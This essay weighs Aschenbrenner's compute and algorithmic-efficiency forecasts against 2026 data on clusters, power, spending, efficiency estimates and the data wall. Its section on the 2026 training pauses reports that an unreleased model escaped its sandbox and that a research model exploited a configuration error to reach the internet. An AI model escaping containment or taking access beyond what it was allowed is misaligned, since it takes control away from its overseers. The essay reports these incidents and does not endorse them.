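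Outside estimates of compute are improving at the company level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) launched a data set on how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI's successor SpaceXAI each use. The data set separates R&D from inference (running finished models for users) and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), counts the capacity a developer uses, including rented chips. It does not make up for the missing estimates for individual 2026 models.

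### Clusters, capital and power in late 2026

The 1 GW cluster that Aschenbrenner projected for 2026 arrived almost on schedule. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data center in August 2024 had 237 MW of power for computing equipment. In June 2026 the largest was xAI's Colossus 2, with 946 MW, and Epoch projected that a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, would reach 1,037 MW in October. Aschenbrenner's figure also includes power for cooling and other overhead, so by his measure the largest sites had probably already passed 1 GW.

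The 2028 step looks much less likely. The record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 0.36 OOMs a year, while his table has power growing by 0.5 OOMs a year. If the recent pace continues from June 2026, the record will reach about 5 GW in mid-2028. The sites that Epoch tracks reach only 2.3 GW by May 2028, less than a quarter of his 10 GW. Companies may still announce others, but a site of that size takes years to build and connect.

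Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. According to Lee, the largest site could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month in December 2025. If GPT-4 took three months to train, that site was at least 60 times as fast as GPT-4's cluster, compared with 46 times on the cluster trend, which starts in August 2022. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, which would make it about 675 times as fast as GPT-4's cluster, compared with about 460 times on the trend. Epoch later projected that Fairwater would not take the power record until May 2028, so the site may be behind schedule.

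At 225 runs a month, the 2 OOMs of extra compute that Aschenbrenner considered very likely by the end of 2027 would occupy Fairwater for about two weeks and require no further breakthrough in construction. The 3 OOMs he considered plausible would occupy the entire site for more than four months, leaving no capacity for experiments or users, unless a company spread the run across several sites.

Spending has also risen steeply. Quartz (2026) reported in May that capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, and was projected to reach $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. Aschenbrenner had forecast worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion for 2026, doubling each year. The four companies' totals are not directly comparable with his forecast, because they include spending unrelated to AI and exclude AI spending by others.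 Their spending grew 84% in 2025 and is projected to grow 45% to 70% in 2026, which is slower than the annual doubling he forecast.

However much data-center operators spend, they can get power only as fast as utilities can deliver it. According to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, utilities have promised operators 500 MW by 2027, for example, then moved the date to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers weren't available sooner. S&P Global (2026) expects data-center power demand to somewhat more than double between 2026 and 2030. Aschenbrenner estimates that AI's power use will increase twentyfold over the same four years, from 5% of American electricity production to 100%. The two forecasts cover different things, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

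### The training pauses of 2026

The growth rates in the 2024 essay don't allow for a developer that stops training despite having the chips and money to continue, which happened more than once in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported for TIME on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to deployment and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

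OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports the company's October 23 announcement that training had restarted on October 1 with internet access blocked. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

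These pauses are tiny when measured in OOMs. At 0.5 OOMs a year, 25 days of lost growth come to 0.03 OOMs, or about 8% less compute. Even that overstates the loss, because new chips kept arriving during the pauses, and a laboratory can use them as soon as it resumes training. Lasting restrictions, such as slower experiments under closer monitoring, or longer pauses after worse incidents could have a larger effect. The trend line can't represent either. A third pause is plausible, since one company has already paused twice within two months.

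### Why the rates must fall after 2030

Aschenbrenner's addendum "It's this decade or bust" treats the current growth in spending and hardware as a one-time gain. Once a single cluster costs about $1 trillion, he expects budgets to grow only as fast as the economy, at 2% a year. He attributes the recent hardware gains to the move from general-purpose processors to AI chips, and from 64-bit and 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, which are faster to multiply. He expects later hardware gains to come only from the slow improvement of ordinary chipmaking.

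By his own figures, spending growth of 2% a year would add 0.01 OOMs of compute annually, and a 35% yearly gain in FLOP per dollar would add 0.13. At the combined rate of 0.14 OOMs a year, each further OOM would take about seven years, compared with two today. If FLOP per dollar instead grew 1.5x a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, each OOM would take a little over five years.

The claim that spending growth must slow is very hard to dispute. If the cost of the largest cluster kept growing at 2.3x a year from $1 trillion in 2030, it would reach $28 trillion in 2034, nearly the whole annual output of the United States. It is less clear when the slowdown will begin, and some evidence suggests an earlier date than his. The power supply may fall behind his schedule by 2028. Epoch AI also finds that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.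 Developers cannot keep extending runs as the drawbacks of waiting for a finished model grow, and Epoch warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 unless they add chips faster.

Developers could postpone the slowdown by controlling a larger share of the world's AI compute and by using more of their R&D compute for the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A single developer that went from OpenAI's share to half of the world's supply would gain 0.5 to 0.7 OOMs, even if the supply didn't grow. Raising the final run from 10% to 50% of R&D compute would add another 0.7. These are one-time gains too, and together they equal two to three years of growth at the current rate, which is consistent with his date of the early 2030s.

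A slowdown in compute would lower the chance of reaching AGI in any given year after 2030, but it has no bearing on whether the fast growth before then will be enough to reach it. Algorithms might keep improving after compute slows, although having fewer chips for experiments could slow that progress too. Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote that investment of $10 trillion a year or more could become plausible if AGI itself raised economic growth substantially, but this would lift the spending limit only if AGI arrived before the money ran short.

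## The second input: algorithmic efficiency

Aschenbrenner also uses 0.5 OOMs a year for algorithmic efficiency, but there is much less evidence for that rate than for the compute rate. Outsiders can estimate the size of a training run from its chips, power and duration, but they have to infer efficiency from how well models perform relative to the compute used to train them. Situational Awareness acknowledges that this became harder once the leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods.

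### How researchers measure it

The simplest procedure fixes a level of performance and tracks the least compute that reaches it:

1. Choose a test and a target score.
2. List the models that reach the target, with their release dates and training compute.
3. Keep only the models that used less compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Plot the compute of those models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line. Its slope is the rate of progress in OOMs a year.

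Hernandez and Brown took this approach to image recognition. They measured how much compute developers needed to match the score of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. By 2019 developers needed only 1/44 of the compute AlexNet had used, a drop of 1.6 OOMs in seven years, or 0.23 OOMs (1.7x) a year.

This procedure needs several models with similar scores, and compute estimates are so scarce that some trend lines have only two or three data points. It also measures how much less compute is now needed to reach an old score, but a forecaster wants to know how much new methods would improve performance at a given amount of compute.

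The alternative is to assume a formula that links compute to performance and let better methods shift it over time. Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which in their preferred version gives the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens as

L = a / N^α + b / D^β

They replaced N and D in the formula with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage every year even when the real ones stay the same. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth in effective compute from better methods alone. They estimated that growth by fitting the modified formula to more than 200 published evaluations.

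This uses far more data, but any error in the formula carries over into the result. The model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI's review of such estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower.

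### The evidence in the 2024 essay

Aschenbrenner thinks the best available data are for ImageNet, from 2012 to 2021. His source, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That is a gain of 2.5x a year, or 0.4 OOMs, which he rounds up to 0.5. The series is good evidence that efficiency can keep improving for most of a decade in a field where researchers publish their methods, but weak evidence of how fast language models improve.

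For language models, Aschenbrenner cites Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 0.43 OOMs a year. Their 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months implies 1.0 to 3.2 OOMs over four years. Aschenbrenner forecasts almost the same range, 1 to 3 OOMs, but does not derive it this way.

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection used to test language models. They left out post-training, and their data end in 2023. Extrapolating their rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, but they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in the data. Compute and methods also improved together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

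Aschenbrenner's third piece of evidence is the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and training text. He estimates the gain at 3x or more, and Ho and colleagues calculate 2x to 4x. This is the most solid number in the list because it follows directly from a published formula, but a lab can make the correction only once.

The largest figures come from prices. Aschenbrenner estimates that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell by nearly 3 OOMs in under two years. In a footnote, he splits this into a 20-fold drop from Google's Minerva to GPT-4 and a 30-fold drop from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, for a total of 600-fold, or 2.8 OOMs.

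The drop from Minerva to GPT-4 is weak evidence about training efficiency. Minerva was expensive mainly because it answered each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. GPT-4 didn't need the repetition because it was a better model, and a developer can get a better model by spending more on training. The second drop did lower the price of each token, but prices also fall when chips get cheaper, sellers accept lower profits, or engineers find ways to run a trained model faster. Aschenbrenner concedes that these figures measure the efficiency of running models and may not match the gains in training.

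*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for some of these other causes. It finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year. The decline is about 3x a year after keeping only open models, to control for the effects of competition, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. The adjusted decline supports Aschenbrenner's rate, which the raw declines greatly overstate.

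### Newer estimates

Estimates of the rate of efficiency progress have not converged since 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that published rates still differ by an order of magnitude, a wider spread than for any other input to its model of automated AI research.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces text prediction with a single ability score estimated from 38 benchmarks. The authors first asked how much the score rises with compute when methods and data stay the same. Only three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data to answer this, and on average they gained 0.39 points per OOM of compute. The authors then estimated that, at constant compute, better methods raised the scores of frontier models by 0.30 points a year. Dividing the two gives the rate:

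0.30 / 0.39 = 0.77 OOMs a year, or about 6x

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 0.39. Two of the Llama families imply 5x and 4x a year, while Llama 3.1, which gained less from extra compute, implies 20x. The paper treats that last figure as doubtful but keeps it for lack of a strong reason to drop it, so the full range is 1x to 50x.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effects of compute, release date and developer. Matching a late-2024 score with early-2023 methods would have taken 7.5 times the compute, or roughly 3.5x a year over the 1.6 or so years between the midpoints of the two periods. This rate covers only progress shared by the whole field, because the regression counts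 each company's private advantages as part of the developer effect.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team. He applied the four-step procedure at intervals of five points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average using weights he chose by judgment was 57x. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

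Epoch AI's review gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Its author says this estimate might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Gain per year | OOMs in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | about 3x | 1–3, best guess about 2 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5x (1.4x–8x) | 1.6 (0.6–3.6) |
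| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | about 3x (1.5x–64x) | 1.9 (0.7–7.2) |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 3.5x | 2.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x (1x–50x) | 3.1 (0–6.8) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10x (2x–50x) | 4.0 (1.2–6.8) |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 4.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57x | 7.0 |

The interval for Ho and colleagues is wider here than in their paper because Epoch AI recalculated it with updated data. A factor-of-two disagreement about the yearly rate also grows to 1.2 OOMs over four years. Even so, every central estimate in the table is at least 1.6 OOMs, so Aschenbrenner's low end of 1 now looks cautious. According to Epoch AI's review, Cotra's 2020 forecast underestimated the rate.

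### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread comes from the choice of target score. Scher's individual lines range from 2x a year at one score to 30,000x a year at another. The 30,000x line starts with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less, a drop too large to be a week's progress in algorithmic efficiency.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that models like Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B made up for inefficient methods with extra compute, so catching up to them was unusually easy. Scher reran the analysis without those two. The weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and Shah accepted that the two models were not the main cause of the result. He still thought that later models looked better partly because their developers had trained for the benchmarks.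 But he forecast a 13-fold fall in compute on the same index over the next year, so he and Scher disagreed mainly about what the index measures.

The measured gain also depends on the subject of the test. Mertens and colleagues found a shared gain of 7.5x on MMLU-Pro but 11x on difficult math problems, which they think some developers had targeted.

A larger difference is between catch-up progress and progress at the frontier. Once one model has shown an ability, other developers know it is possible and can often copy the method. They can also use the strong model to write training data for a weaker one, or train the weaker one to imitate the strong model's outputs (distillation). The first developer to reach a new level has none of these advantages.

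Mertens and colleagues found that among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. When small developers are included, the drop is about 8,000-fold. But in the same data, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

That frontier result probably overstates compute's contribution. The comparison starts with Llama 2 70B as the best model in its first period, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4. It also assumes that frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate. By Epoch's figures, compute grew 5- to 24-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, or 0.7 to 1.4 OOMs. The shared gain in methods was 0.9 OOMs, so the two contributions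 look comparable.

The costs of training and running a model can also fall at different rates. Scher compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models, released 7.5 months apart. The newer one used a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it costs more to use because it writes much longer answers at a similar price per token. Prices per token don't reflect the length of answers. For a fixed level of ability, they have fallen 9x, 40x or 900x a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI figures that Scher cites. Gundlach and colleagues count the full cost of running a benchmark and find that it falls 5x to 10x a year. They also find that the cost of running frontier models is rising 3x to 18x a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer.

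Some of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from better data. Epoch AI's review compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If algorithms had improved 10x a year, they would have become a million times more efficient over that period, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. The review suggests that much of the gain comes from cleaner and more targeted training text, and from text written by other models. In an early example of distillation, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model with 3% of its training compute. If an estimate counts only the small model's compute, this looks like a 30-fold gain in efficiency.

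Gains from architecture seem to arrive in occasional jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains in its experiments to the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. It attributes most of the rest to the Chinchilla correction. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with only about 20%, based on a statistical fit to published models. Neither figure is firm, and the 72% relies on small models and a long extrapolation. If the higher figure is right, a steady trend is less reliable than Aschenbrenner assumes, since much of the past gain came from two discoveries that can't be repeated. He expects growing research budgets to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, and thinks another discovery on the scale of the transformer, worth about 10x, is possible.

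### Which rate a forecast of frontier ability can use

Forecasting AGI requires an estimate of how far better methods improve the best model when compute is held fixed. Catch-up rates don't measure this. If the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce that model with less compute, but Epoch AI's review points out that it does not let a new run of 10^25 FLOP go beyond it. The sum should therefore exclude the 16x to 60x figures and raw price declines. They are more useful for judging how quickly an ability will spread. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3x to 60x a year to warn that regulators would have to keep lowering any compute threshold, and that dangerous models might eventually fit on clusters nobody monitors.

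That leaves roughly 3x to 6x a year, or 1.9 to 3.1 OOMs in four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess of 2 OOMs is at the low end of this range, and his maximum is about equal to the high end. The higher rate is harder to compare with his estimates, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes reasoning models among the frontier models it measures, while Aschenbrenner counts reasoning as unhobbling.

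Its published scores allow a rough check of how much this matters. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gain of 1.05 points. GPT-5 used about 4.8 times as much compute, which should add 0.26 points at 0.39 points per OOM. The remaining 0.79 points are equivalent to 2.0 OOMs. The trend of 0.5 OOMs a year would have given 1.2 OOMs over the 2.4 years between the two releases.

GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scores 2.09, a gain of 0.49 points over GPT-4. It used 5 to 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, which by itself should have added 0.26 to 0.53 points. Better methods therefore contributed between zero and 0.6 OOMs in nearly two years, compared with the roughly 1 OOM that the trend predicts.

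These numbers depend on the slope from the Llama models and on uncertain compute estimates. With the slope from Llama 3.1 alone, the gain for GPT-4.5 could reach 1.1 OOMs. Even so, much of the recent progress in frontier efficiency appears to have come from reasoning. A forecaster who uses 6x a year and then adds reasoning as unhobbling would count it twice. The 3x rate fits Aschenbrenner's definition better because it covers only pretraining, but it describes models up to 2023, and GPT-4.5 may have fallen short of it.

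The rate a forecaster uses may not apply equally to small and large runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test.

### The data wall

Aschenbrenner's most serious doubt about the trend was that laboratories would run out of training text. Code was scarcer than general web text, and public repositories held only a few trillion tokens of it.

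His figures imply a rough date for the problem. Training on the 30 trillion tokens of a deduplicated Common Crawl sixteen times, about the most repetition that still helps, would use 480 trillion tokens, or 32 times what Llama 3 used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the average growth of training datasets at 2.5x a year. At that pace, developers starting from Llama 3 in April 2024 would reach the limit in early 2028. They would feel the shortage sooner because repeated text is less useful than new text, though private data and web pages outside Common Crawl would delay it.

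He guessed that laboratories would get around it. He argued that a language model skims a textbook once at great speed, while a student stops to think, discusses the material and works through practice problems. Training that imitated the student could extract much more from the same text. His precedent was AlphaGo, which learned Go from human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had also said that he did not expect data to hold back progress.

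So far this guess has held up well. Frontier models kept improving after mid-2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that their scores rose 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and 0.69 points a year afterward, although the paper's test for such accelerations often gives false alarms. Every model that set a new record in its data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a type that developers train partly through the kind of practice Aschenbrenner had described.

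Laboratories also changed what they train on. Epoch AI's review describes a move from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and text written by models. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data, including reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practices tasks.

This doesn't rule out a shortage of web text. A scarcity of good new text could explain the small efficiency gain estimated above for GPT-4.5, but so could other causes, such as a training run that went less well. Practice also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so it may be a poorer substitute for text in fields without clear answers.

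Aschenbrenner's predictions about competition were less accurate. He expected the search for a way around the wall to widen the gaps between laboratories and make it much harder for open models to compete, because the key ideas would be secret. In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* still placed several laboratories within months of one another. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, had also come close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute.

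## Do the gains from compute and algorithms add?

Adding OOMs of training compute to OOMs of algorithmic efficiency, as Aschenbrenner does, is correct by definition for a single finished model, because effective compute is the product of the two. A forecaster needs more than this, because he measures the two rates separately, often on different models, and projects them side by side. The projected rates add up to the growth of effective compute only under three conditions:

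- A new method saves the same multiple of compute at every scale.
- No gain appears in both rates.
- A change in one rate leaves the other unchanged.

None of these holds exactly, and the resulting errors do not all point the same way.

### Methods whose value changes with scale

Suppose a new method gives a 2x gain at 10^24 FLOP and a 10x gain at 10^26 FLOP, and a laboratory increases its training compute from the first level to the second over four years.

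| | Training compute | Multiplier | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^24 | 2x | 2 × 10^24 |
| Four years later | 10^26 | 10x | 10^27 |

A forecaster who tests the method at the start and treats its 2x as fixed will expect 2 × 10^26 after four years, which is five times too low. Another forecaster, who sees only the finished models, will find that A rose from 2x to 10x. He will project that algorithms keep improving by about 0.17 OOMs a year, even though nobody invented anything during those four years. If compute then stays at 10^26, A will stop growing, but his forecast will keep rising.

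*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods by whether their benefit depends on scale. Compute-independent methods help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent methods help mainly in large runs and may do nothing or even do harm in small ones.

The team first estimated the value of past advances from published results. They put the transformer, which they classify as compute-dependent, at 20x to 50x. The best earlier system for English-to-German translation used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and a transformer outperformed it with 3.3 × 10^18.

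They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, changing one method at a time. For each change, they counted how many training steps the altered model needed to reach the original's final loss. Each step uses about the same number of FLOP for a given model size, so the ratio of steps gives the multiplier. If the altered model never reached that loss, they compared the two at the altered model's best loss.

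| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (rescales values inside the network) | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the position of each token) | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention (uses the chip's memory better) | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention (relates each token to fewer others) | 0.52x | 0.96x |

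The last two methods, classed as compute-dependent in the paper, went from clearly harmful to nearly neutral. But the supposedly compute-independent methods also depended on scale. Their combined gain fell from 0.54 to 0.26 OOMs when the model roughly doubled in size, so the label fits them poorly.

Two sizes this close together can suggest whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale, but not how large it would be in a frontier run. Josephson's estimate that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain therefore relies on the published results, mainly those for the transformer.

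*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures the scale effect more directly. The MIT team trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the part of the loss above the floor. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

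Dividing the exponents shows how the multiplier grows. One OOM of extra compute for a transformer reduces the loss as much as 0.093 / 0.067 = 1.39 OOMs would for an LSTM. If s is the extra 0.39, effective compute measured in LSTM terms grows each year by

g = (1 + s) × g_C + g_A

where g_C is the growth of compute and g_A is the growth from new methods at a fixed scale. Simple addition assumes that s is zero.

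The team estimates that the main advances between 2012 and 2023 together give a gain of roughly 20x at 10^16 FLOP but 3,360x at 1.3 × 10^22, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. The second figure is an extrapolation, and Epoch AI points out in its review that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP. If the gap between the exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the 3,360x could become anything from 485x to 35,860x, a range of 1.9 OOMs. It is much more certain that the lines diverge than that any particular multiplier holds at the frontier.

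The growth in A also depends on the starting point, which matters for a count that begins at GPT-4. The MIT team considers a sequence of modern transformers that use the same methods and increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year, or 0.21 OOMs, when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2x when measured against an ordinary transformer.

GPT-4 is itself a transformer, so its scaling curve already includes the steeper slope. Ho and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2023, which covers the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If their rate of about 0.5 OOMs a year contains the full 0.21, then about 0.85 of the 2 OOMs that Aschenbrenner expects from algorithms over four years would be compute growth counted a second time. That is an upper estimate, because the statistical model Ho and colleagues used does not treat LSTMs as a fixed baseline.

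Some newer methods may also depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research nonprofit Forethought, discusses mixture of experts, a design in which each token activates only part of the network. The MIT team assumes a constant 2x gain from this design. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20 FLOP. It also cites work in which filtering the training data helps small runs but loses its value in large ones, so correcting for scale doesn't necessarily raise the total.

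### Gains that enter the sum twice

The easiest way to count a gain twice is to add falling prices as a separate gain. The price of a given ability can fall for several reasons, and the forecast already counts most of them.

| Cause of the price fall | Where it belongs in the count |
|---|---|
| Cheaper or faster chips | Compute, through FLOP per dollar |
| A small model that learned from a large one | Partly compute, through the large model's training run |
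| Better post-training | Unhobbling |
| Lower profit margins | Nowhere, since no model has improved |
| Better pretraining methods | Algorithmic efficiency |

According to *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, training a GPT-3-level model now takes an estimated 414 times less hardware than the original did, but only 170 times less compute. Better hardware presumably accounts for the remaining factor of 2.4. A forecaster who enters 414x under algorithms and also counts faster chips under compute has added the same 0.4 OOMs twice.

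Removing the effect of hardware prices isn't enough either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, compares three estimates of algorithmic progress with halving times of 6 to 8 months, and argues that their close agreement is misleading because they measure different things. One is the rate of about 3x a year that *The Price of Progress* derived from prices, and the essay attributes that rate mostly to distillation. If so, the price data support Aschenbrenner's rate for pretraining much less than the matching numbers suggest.

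Distillation can cause one gain to be counted twice, as compute and as algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the best model so far took 10^25 FLOP to train. A laboratory trains a larger model with 10^26 FLOP, then uses its answers to train a smaller one, which matches the larger model with only 10^25 FLOP. The largest run has grown by 1 OOM, and the compute needed for the new level of ability seems to have fallen tenfold, which looks like 1 OOM of algorithmic efficiency. Adding them gives 2 OOMs, the equivalent of a 10^27 FLOP run with the old methods. But the best model is only as good as a 10^26 FLOP run with those methods, so the true gain is 1 OOM.

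The forecaster can avoid the error by leaving distilled models out of the efficiency estimate or by adding the large model's compute to the small model's. Both methods require knowing which models learned from others, and labs rarely disclose this. In its review, Epoch AI says there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

Post-training creates a similar problem because its gains can fall under both algorithmic progress and unhobbling. Aschenbrenner illustrates algorithmic progress with the falling cost of scoring about 50% on the MATH benchmark. He also lists GPT-4's rise from about 50% to 72% on MATH as unhobbling, because it came from better post-training. The same improvement can lower the cost of reaching 50%, so it could be counted twice. His total avoids this error because he gives unhobbling no number, but a forecaster who adds a rate for unhobbling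 has to check for it.

Gains from different algorithmic improvements also overlap with each other. The gains the MIT team measured for individual methods multiply to 21.7x, but all the methods together gave only 7.9x. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 study by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, found a similar shortfall. They combined model designs and training texts from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on up to 10^19 FLOP. Better designs alone gave 1.24x a year and better text alone 1.51x, which would multiply to 1.87x, but together they gave 1.57x. Over six years that is about 15x instead of 43x, or 1.2 OOMs instead of 1.6.

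In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, the combined gain from three methods was within about 6% of the product of their separate gains. How much the gains overlap therefore depends on the methods, and a forecaster who estimates a rate from a list of published improvements will tend to overstate it. A rate measured on whole models, such as the one from Ho and colleagues, avoids this problem because it already accounts for the overlap.

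### If compute growth slows

Simple addition assumes that algorithms would keep improving by 0.5 OOMs a year even if compute grew more slowly. If algorithmic progress instead depends on compute growth, the strength of that dependence can be expressed as an elasticity, the percentage by which algorithmic progress slows for each 1% cut in compute growth. As an illustration, if compute growth halved from 0.5 to 0.25 OOMs a year and the elasticity were 0.5, algorithmic progress would slow by 25%, from 0.5 to 0.375 OOMs a year.

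| Elasticity | Compute | Algorithms | Total per year | Years to gain 5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10 |

If both trends continue, 5 OOMs would take five years. Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute matters most after 2030, when Aschenbrenner's own figures imply compute growth of about 0.14 OOMs a year. Total growth is then 0.64 OOMs a year if algorithmic progress is independent of compute, and about 0.46 if its elasticity to compute is 0.5.

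Nobody has measured this elasticity, but Forethought provides a rough indication, based on an earlier version of the MIT results. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold, or 0.54 OOMs a year. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, or 0.27 OOMs a year. Stopping compute growth would have halved the rate, as an elasticity of 0.5 implies. The match is partly luck, because fixing compute at a different level would give a different answer. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so progress after the transformer would have been much slower.

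This calculation covers only the extra gains from using known methods at larger scale. Researchers also need compute to find new methods. Epoch AI's review cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. Forethought adds that a compute-dependent method is easier to notice at large scale, where its advantage over a well-tuned older method is bigger.

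Tom Davidson disagrees that this is a tight constraint. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies in his Epoch AI article that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. He thereby largely concedes that discovery doesn't require frontier-sized runs. If so, discovery depends on the total compute available for research, which can keep growing while the largest run does not.

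Recent progress does not show whether algorithms would keep advancing if research compute stopped growing. Epoch AI's review notes that abilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. But OpenAI's research compute probably kept growing in 2025, even though GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

The gains from compute also depend on algorithms. Dwarkesh argues that better model designs helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, since scaling up without them makes training unstable or exhausts the chips' memory. Without that research, developers might not have been able to use all the compute they bought.

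Because of these links, a factor's share of effective compute is a poor guide to how much of the progress it caused. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the gains in language modeling to more compute and the rest to algorithms. They use Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could arrive. This divides credit fairly, but it does not measure how much progress would have remained without the extra compute. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives the same caution about its own breakdown.

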